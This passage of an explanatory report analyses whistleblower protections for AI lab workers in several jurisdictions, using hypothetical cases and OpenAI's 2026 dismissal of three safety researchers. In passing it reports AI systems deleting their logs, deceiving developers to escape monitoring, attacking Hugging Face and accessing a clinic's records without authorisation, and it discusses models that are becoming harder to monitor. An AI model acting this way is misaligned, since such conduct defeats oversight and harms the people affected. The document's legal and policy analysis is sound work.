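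The directive also protects some people who go public, which SB 53 never does. A worker may go public if she has told the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months. She may go public at once if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, or that the authorities would probably do nothing.

In the UK, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reasonably believes that her report is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not it is illegal. She can report to her employer or to one of a list of official bodies, each of which covers a particular field. A worker whose concern is purely about AI may have trouble finding the right body.

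She may also tell somebody else, but the conditions are stricter. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and she must not be acting for personal gain. Usually, she must also have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The tribunal then decides whether it was reasonable to tell that person.

| Law | Who it protects | Can the danger be lawful? | Who may receive the report |
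|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | No | Government agencies, managers, colleagues able to investigate |
| California, SB 53 danger reports | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Yes, above 50 people or $1 billion | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues able to investigate |
| New York, section 740 | Employees and many contractors | Yes | Supervisors; public bodies, usually after telling the employer |
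| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Yes | Government agencies, supervisors, officers, board members |
| Federal bill (not yet law) | Employees and contractors | Yes | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
| EU directive | Staff, contractors, applicants, some relatives | Rarely | Internal channels, authorities; sometimes the public |
| UK, 1996 Act | Employees and many other workers | Yes, if it endangers health or safety | Employer, listed official bodies; sometimes others |

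### How a worker proves retaliation

A worker who sues must first show that she made a report the law protects. Many cases would fail at this step, because telling a manager that a launch feels rushed may not count as reporting a breach of law or a catastrophic risk.

She must then show that the employer knew she had made the report. This is easy if she sent it to her manager under her own name. If she reported anonymously, she has to prove that someone worked out who she was. Anonymity can therefore protect her job but weaken her case if she is later dismissed.

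The hardest thing to prove is usually that the report led to the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues wrote that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to what she had raised and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell whether her objections or the alleged discrimination led to the dismissal. The outcome of such cases depends heavily on what each side has to prove.

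Some laws require but-for causation, meaning that the worker must prove she would have kept her job if she hadn't made the report. The US Supreme Court applied this test to retaliation claims under federal discrimination law in 2013. Under other laws, she must prove only that the report was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision. If she does, the employer must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

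SB 53 uses the contributing-factor test. The employee has to show only that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Section 1102.5 works the same way, and so would the federal bill.

Suppose the evidence shows that a worker's report played some part in her dismissal, but there is a 60% chance the company would have dismissed her without it. Under but-for causation she loses, because there is only a 40% chance that the report made the difference. Under the contributing-factor test, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Courts don't put a number on that standard, but if it means about 75%, the company's 60% isn't enough and she wins. At 90% she would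 lose under both tests, and at 30% she would win under both. The choice of test matters most when the company's stated reason is plausible but not overwhelming, which probably describes many dismissals for unapproved work.

The Supreme Court explained the contributing-factor test in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research for UBS's clients about bonds backed by commercial mortgages, and he had to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that trading desk leaders were pressing him to slant the reports, and UBS dismissed him soon after. A jury found for him under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies.

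An appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge hadn't told the jury that Murray must prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a worker doesn't have to show that the boss felt hostile or wanted revenge, only that the report contributed to the decision. A manager who dismisses a whistleblower, sincerely thinking she would be happier elsewhere, may still be retaliating.

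In 2025 the appeals court set aside Murray's verdict again, this time because the judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the bank's decision. The court held that Murray had to show that his report actually influenced the decision, not merely that it might have.

The ruling doesn't bind Californian courts when they apply SB 53, but it is directly relevant to the federal bill, which takes its burdens of proof from the same aviation law as Sarbanes-Oxley. The same argument is going on over federal civil servants, where some of those whose job includes reporting problems have had to prove "actual retaliation". Grassley has introduced a separate bill to give them the easier contributing-factor test, according to Capitol Releases.

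Under the EU directive, if a worker shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the harm is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. In the UK, by contrast, a dismissal is automatically unfair only if the report was the sole or main reason for it, so an employer with two real reasons can win if the report was the smaller one.

### Mara reports what her unapproved test found

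Mara's report on Monday and her test on Saturday are legally separate acts. She made the report to her manager, who is a proper recipient under all these laws, so the first difficulty is the content of the report.

Mara tests models before launch, so she is probably a covered employee under SB 53. But the fact that a model deletes its logs in 12 of 300 tasks doesn't clearly show that it is about to kill 50 people. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, but not if it does so in a test designed to bring out that behaviour, as hers probably was. She would do better to argue that her results make the company's launch report materially false. That would be a breach of SB 53, which she could report whether or not she was a covered employee.

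Friday's dismissal came four days after her report on Monday. If the report was protected, that timing helps her show that it contributed to the dismissal. The company would answer that it would have dismissed her for Saturday's test alone. That would be hard to prove by clear and convincing evidence because of the colleague with the reminder email. But the company can also point out that on Wednesday she sent transcripts to an evaluator, whom neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 lists as a recipient. She would have had a fairly strong case if she had stopped after Monday.

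Mara might also ask for a temporary order to get her job back. The order can't stop a company from disciplining someone for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". Mara could argue that the test is closely related to her claim because her report came from it. The company would argue that switching off the monitor was misconduct, whatever she reported afterwards.

The English Court of Appeal decided a similar case in 2006. A teacher at Bolton School believed that its new computer network was insecure, so he broke into it to prove this and told the school. The school gave him a formal warning, and he resigned and sued. The court ruled against him because the school had disciplined him for the break-in, which the law did not protect, rather than for reporting the weakness. A court in London would probably decide Mara's case the same way.

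Mara might be better protected in Paris. Under the EU directive, a whistleblower isn't liable for how she acquired or accessed the information she reported, unless doing so was itself a crime. Turning off a monitor on her employer's isolated cluster may not be a crime. But Mara produced her evidence by running an experiment, and a court might decide that the rule covers only information that already existed.

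Her employment status could also change the result. If she did the same work in California as a freelance contractor, neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 would protect her report unless she persuaded a court that she was an employee. New York's law might protect a contractor's report.

### Lena sends a design to an evaluator

Lena, an engineer, thinks that the people who monitor her company's next model will be unable to see most of its reasoning. She sends the design to an outside evaluator under contract to the company. Californian law does not protect this disclosure, even though the evaluator is expert and discreet. Her employer may dismiss her even if she is right about the danger. It may also sue her, because trade-secret immunity covers only disclosures to government officials and lawyers.

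She would be much safer taking the design to her own lawyer to report a suspected breach of SB 53, such as a false public statement about how well the company can monitor its models. The immunity would then cover her. The Attorney General would also be a proper recipient.

If the design is dangerous but lawful, even reporting it to the Attorney General carries a slight risk. Under SB 53, the company couldn't punish Lena, as a covered employee, for reporting a catastrophic risk, or enforce a contract that prevented the report. But the federal immunity might not apply, because it requires a suspected violation of law. She could lower the risk by describing the danger and leaving out the design until someone with the legal power to demand it asked for it.

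An employer can remove the problem by making an agreement with the evaluator that covers designs and invites staff to discuss them. Lena would then have disclosed nothing without permission. Anthropic's agreement with METR invites conversation but excludes model architecture, so it wouldn't help her.

If she worked in the EU, the evaluator still wouldn't count as an authority. In the UK, she could at least argue that it was reasonable to tell the evaluator. A tribunal would consider how serious the danger was, whether she had raised it with her employer first, and whether the evaluator could keep the information confidential.

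### Owen reports Mara

In California, Owen could easily have less protection than Mara, even though she broke a safety rule and he is trying to get it enforced. Section 1102.5 covers breaches of law, but Mara broke a company rule. If a manager who liked Mara's work dismissed Owen for reporting her, he might have only the company's own policy to rely on.

The law would probably protect Owen if the rule about monitors appears in the company's published safety framework. A large developer that doesn't follow its framework breaks SB 53, so Owen could reasonably believe that he was reporting an illegal act. The company might argue that one employee's lapse isn't a failure of the whole framework. Owen wouldn't need to be a covered employee. He would also have a good claim if he had reported Samir, whose model got into a dental clinic's records, because unauthorised access to another organisation's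 computers can be a crime.

British law may give Owen more protection. Reports about a breach of a "legal obligation" can qualify for protection, and tribunals have read this to include obligations under an employment contract. Mara's contract presumably required her to follow the company's safety rules. Owen would still need to reasonably believe that reporting her served the public interest, which is easier to show when a report is about someone disabling a safety monitor than when it is about a disputed expense claim.

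How Owen found out about the test also matters. He saw it in job records he was allowed to read. If he had guessed Mara's password and searched her files, his report could still be protected, but his employer could discipline him for the search, just as it could discipline Mara for the test.

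## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all warned about the dangers of OpenAI's technology, but OpenAI says it dismissed them for a different reason. As with Mara, the dispute is over whether the company dismissed them for how they handled information or for what they said. Mara's employer had job records that proved what she did, but OpenAI has published almost none of its evidence.

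In covering the dismissals, reporters describe contact with an outside researcher, an unapproved messaging app and an executive's email. Nobody seems to have publicly accused any of the three researchers of running an experiment without permission, so the case concerns unapproved disclosure rather than unauthorised work. Some machine-written news summaries wrongly say that OpenAI dismissed them over "independent AI activities".

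### What the three worked on

In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that companies should keep models' written reasoning (chain of thought) readable. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Korbak went to OpenAI to continue this work. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their October letter to the company's safety bodies, that Korbak had co-written OpenAI's safety strategy and investigated why its Astra-class models had become harder for people to monitor. Balesni, who had helped to found the safety group Apollo Research, tested OpenAI's models for misaligned behaviour.

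Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. At OpenAI she co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI work so that safety research can catch up. A petition calling for pacing was signed by 394 OpenAI employees.

OpenAI's leaders knew that at least one of the three researchers, Balesni, wanted companies to avoid designs that let models reason at length without writing the reasoning down. In the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies do this. According to The Wall Street Journal, Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal,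 which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company agreed to let METR investigate. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact with METR. Balesni also worked on the investigation.

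METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. This made him part of an inquiry that OpenAI had approved, while he was also campaigning over how AI companies should design their models. An OpenAI employee who answered his question about what an agent had done could easily have told him something about the design of the agent's underlying model. This doesn't show that anyone did, but it helps explain why the company later worried about him.

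METR's report in late August caused OpenAI a lot of trouble. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic days later, told the Journal that the report had shocked him. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when its board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and what part it had played in overseeing the work with independent auditors.

So OpenAI may have had a reason to resent the people who helped METR. But it had invited METR in, and it apparently gave Korbak the job even though he had argued for more access than it wanted to allow. A company that meant to hide the attack would probably have chosen someone else.

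### A leak and three phones

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but also worried publicly about starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

Within weeks OpenAI told employees it was investigating the leak. Its security team questioned several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the three researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators found that some of the three had set those messages to disappear.

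As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI suspected that one or more employees had told Greenblatt about the design and that he had then told The Information. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They must mean sharing it without permission, because Korbak's job was to help METR understand OpenAI's records. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information and says he never shares such information with reporters. His quoted denial doesn't address what OpenAI staff may have told him.

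OpenAI had a good reason to investigate a leak about a model's design, but being a suspect is weak evidence against any of the three. Korbak had studied why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, which is close to the subject of the article, so investigators would have wanted to question him whether or not he was guilty. OpenAI doesn't seem to have publicly named anyone as the source.

### From the dismissals to OpenAI's reply

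About a week after the security team examined the phones, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. This probably happened slightly before 1 October, the date most people give, which is when OpenAI confirmed the dismissals. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) is time-stamped 11:04 a.m. Californian time on 1 October, so if the meetings were at 2 p.m. Californian time, they took place on 30 September at the latest.

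In its first statement OpenAI blamed the mishandling of sensitive information, and it told CBS News that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

The three then wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outside experts. Zico Kolter chairs the committee, which oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent.

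On 7 October a research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. The researchers published their letter the next day and posted their own accounts of the dismissals on X.

OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October. It said its investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but declined to discuss individual cases. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes the full text of the reply. The Journal published the most detailed account about two weeks later, including OpenAI's replies to some of the researchers' claims.

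The reasons that the three report are different, and so is the evidence about them.

### Korbak and METR

Korbak wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job over the way he communicated with METR. He said that nobody told him what he had done or when, and that he got nothing in writing. He later told the Journal that OpenAI had called it a breach of trust that he "interacted with a third party through unsanctioned channels". This account is more specific than his first, but the two are compatible if "the way" he communicated meant the app he used.

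Korbak had talked to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's Slack workspace and Signal. A company spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved Signal for this, and its published policy lists unapproved communication channels among its examples of misconduct. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job. That is a strong defence of the contact itself, but a weaker defence of using Signal, because he could have said the same things on Slack.

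Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages as a reason for dismissing them. Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. It protects people whose phones are stolen, but it also stops an investigator from checking what they wrote. If Korbak sent Greenblatt nothing he shouldn't have, the setting erased messages that could have cleared him. It would help to know when he switched it on, because it was probably a habit if he did so before the leak, but doing so after OpenAI announced the investigation would look like destroying evidence.

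The spokeswoman also said using Signal was not the sole reason for the dismissals, but OpenAI hasn't publicly said what Korbak did besides use Signal. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

### Balesni and outside safety groups

Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

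According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter describes his work as a cross-company effort to keep models monitorable, which he could hardly do without talking to people at other organisations. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

If so, the limits of the authorisation matter a great deal. A manager who agrees that Balesni may discuss one proposal hasn't necessarily agreed to months of private messages about anything else. Removing secrets from a document also requires judgement, because even a request that companies not build a certain kind of model could suggest that OpenAI was considering one. In this case the request probably revealed little, because Greenblatt had already written his own proposal on the same subject.

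"Speaking too much" is an odd way to describe a leak. If investigators had found a message that gave away a design, the company could have told Balesni which one. But they may have found only a long series of chats whose contents had disappeared, and decided they could no longer trust him. That would be a real reason to dismiss him, but it wouldn't show that he had leaked anything.

Balesni thinks that OpenAI dismissed the three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

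### Wang and the executive's email

Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for work, and says she asked the company nearly a year ago to remove that access, but it never did. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake. She says she reported this immediately and showed nobody the contents. The researchers say in their letter that she told an executive about it, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

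OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company "didn’t have a problem with the access itself". She may have meant that OpenAI didn't blame Wang for having access, but objected to Wang reading the emails or to something Wang did afterwards. If she didn't mean that, the company has abandoned the reason Wang says it gave her.

By Wang's account, she made a good-faith mistake and promptly admitted it. OpenAI wrote in its reply of 9 October that it would "continue to be extremely forgiving" of such mistakes, so either she has left out something important or the company didn't keep to its own standard. Mail systems normally record who opened which emails, so OpenAI should be able to tell how many emails "repeatedly" refers to.

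The reported reason for Wang's dismissal also has no obvious connection with Greenblatt or METR. According to KJZZ, OpenAI said that the mishandling of information went beyond the work with an outside evaluation group. That fits Wang's case, but it would also fit any other breach the company might have in mind.

### The two accounts side by side

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | How far they agree |
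|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an investigation first? | Yes, a thorough one | Security staff questioned them and looked at their phones | Agreed, except on how thorough it was |
| Did they use Signal? | Yes, without approval | Korbak says he did, and defends disappearing messages as normal practice | Its use is agreed, its seriousness disputed |
| Did they have permission for their outside contacts? | They mishandled information outside company procedures | They coordinated the contacts with board members and top executives | Disputed |
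| Did they leak to The Information? | No public accusation | No | Only the researchers have answered |
| Did Wang misuse the inbox? | The access itself wasn't a problem | One email opened by mistake, then reported | Her access is agreed, her use of it unclear |
| Did they do anything else? | Yes, more than one breach and a wider breach of trust | They know of no breach that would justify dismissal | Only OpenAI asserts it |
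| Did OpenAI explain itself in writing? | It keeps employment matters private | No | Only the researchers have answered |
| Was safety advocacy the reason? | No | Yes | Disputed |

Many of these answers are compatible. Korbak and Balesni could have broken the rule about messaging apps without leaking anything. OpenAI could also have found a real breach and punished it more harshly because it was tired of the people involved. Under the contributing-factor test, that harsher punishment would count as retaliation if a protected report was part of the reason OpenAI was tired of them.

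### Does it look like a pretext?

The timing of the dismissals looks suspicious, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI was punishing critics. According to The Straits Times, Balesni wrote on X on 10 September that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. About three weeks later both had lost their jobs. But the leak investigation also took place that September, so the dates would look much the same if OpenAI had dismissed them because it thought they had mishandled information.

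OpenAI didn't dismiss all 394 of its employees who had signed the petition for slower AI development. This helps its case only a little, because a company could frighten critics by dismissing a few prominent ones.

It is also suspicious that one investigation ended with the dismissal of three prominent safety researchers, apparently for different reasons. However, the leaked story was about how well people can monitor Astra, and the employees who knew most about this, and had the most contact with Greenblatt, were mainly safety researchers. An honest investigation would therefore have examined them especially closely, and might have found breaches, such as Wang's email access, that the same scrutiny would also have found among salespeople. We would know more if OpenAI said who else it questioned and what happened to them.

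The company's explanations have been vague but largely consistent. Its statements all refer to sensitive information and trust, and the only apparent change concerns Wang's email access. Vagueness alone is weak evidence of a pretext. If, for illustration, companies gave vague public reasons in 95% of pretextual dismissals and 90% of genuine ones, someone who initially thought a pretext was 50% likely should raise that estimate to only about 51% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90)).

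Evidence about how OpenAI treated other employees could be far more informative. Suppose that colleagues who used Signal in the same way had received only a warning, and that outsiders would find such a difference in treatment in 60% of pretextual dismissals but only 10% of genuine ones. The same person should then raise their probability of pretext from 50% to about 86%.

Employers have ordinary reasons to say little publicly about a dismissal: protecting the employee's privacy and avoiding a defamation lawsuit. OpenAI may also have learned from its dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner. The newsletter thezvi suggested that OpenAI looked worse after he told people exactly which action OpenAI had cited for firing him.

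But an employee's privacy is no reason to keep the details from the employee. On 8 October Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns. Later that month, they said they had still not received a written explanation. In its public note, OpenAI did not say whether it had told them about the wider breach of trust. The lack of a letter doesn't prove a pretext, since a cautious lawyer might advise against putting reasons in writing. But it makes the accusation harder for the three to answer, and OpenAI could have written to them privately.

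The evidence that OpenAI's stated reason was a pretext is strongest in Wang's case, if her account is complete. It is weaker for Korbak and Balesni, because OpenAI can point to a published rule about communication channels. Breaking that rule might justify a warning, or dismissal if they used the app to hide a leak, but nobody outside the company has seen evidence of a leak.

### Records that would settle it

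Most of the disputed facts ought to be in OpenAI's files:

- **The written policy** on messaging apps and outside contact, as it stood in August and September. OpenAI calls its policies clear, and it could publish the relevant passages without revealing anything about an employee. If they didn't mention apps like Signal, the complaint about channels would be much weaker.
- **The permissions** given to Korbak and Balesni, and the confidentiality terms that covered Greenblatt while he worked for METR. They would show whether the two were allowed to tell him about a model's design, and whether anyone had limited how they could contact him.
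- **The investigation file**, especially its dates. If managers had discussed getting rid of the three before 1 September, the leak was probably an excuse. If they decided only after investigators had found a particular disclosure, OpenAI's account would be much more believable.
- **The mail records** for the executive's inbox, along with Wang's request to remove her access and her report of the mistake.
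- **Other employees' cases**, including the people whom the security team questioned and who kept their jobs.

The researchers could help by giving OpenAI written permission to publish what it found about them. The company might still hold back passages that reveal model designs or identify other staff. It could show those passages to a neutral person who promised to keep them secret, then publish that person's conclusion.

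### What has happened in the courts

None of the three seems to have sued OpenAI by late November 2026. If they sued in California, their conversations with METR and Greenblatt wouldn't count as protected reports, so they would have to rely on what they had told managers. Korbak's warnings about monitoring could plausibly qualify, because they concerned the company's agents and he was probably responsible for managing that kind of risk. But he would have to show that he had reported a specific and substantial danger, and a court might find his warnings too general. Balesni's proposal would have the same problem, perhaps more severely, because it was about models that companies might build in future.

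If one of the researchers overcame that difficulty and showed that the warnings had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed that researcher even without the warnings. It could no longer rely on an unspecified breach of trust, and would probably have to produce many of the records listed above.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack the predictable result of a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state sued under unfair business practice and public nuisance laws, so the court won't decide in this case whether the dismissals were lawful.

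California's lawsuit against OpenAI could still affect what people learn about the dismissals. Korbak and Balesni both helped to investigate the attack, so the state might want to question them, and it might ask for OpenAI's messages with METR. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI will have a chance to answer these allegations.

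### Are other employees afraid to speak?

Most of the evidence that the dismissals have frightened other employees comes from the dismissed researchers. Their letter said that their former colleagues had become afraid, and Korbak later told the Journal the same. Wang wrote that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The researchers have friends inside the company, so they may well know how employees feel, but the employees most likely to contact them are those who sympathise with them.

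The newsletter thezvi quotes two other former employees. Pamela Mishkin wrote that the dismissals had "a chilling effect on any employee dissent", and Girish Sastry accused OpenAI of giving vague explanations in the hope that people would forget. Neither offered evidence of any change in current staff's behaviour. The newsletter also noted that current staff had not commented. Their silence could be due to fear, but they may also not know the facts or not want to discuss a colleague's dismissal in public.

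OpenAI replied that its staff argue about safety every day and that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it hadn't done so by late October, when it announced its pilot. The pilot isn't good evidence that staff speak freely, because employees can avoid an evaluator's questions even when the evaluator is in the building.

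The phone searches may worry people more than the dismissals do. Someone who unlocks a personal phone for her employer may reveal messages to her lawyer or to a regulator, as well as any chats with the suspected leaker. An employee who has never leaked anything could reasonably decide to stop using that phone to contact a lawyer or regulator.

METR could provide better evidence by comparing how readily OpenAI's staff answered its questions before and after the dismissals. AIWI's survey might also show whether OpenAI's staff are more worried than people at other AI companies.

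The researchers also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". OpenAI doesn't seem to have published such rules by late November.
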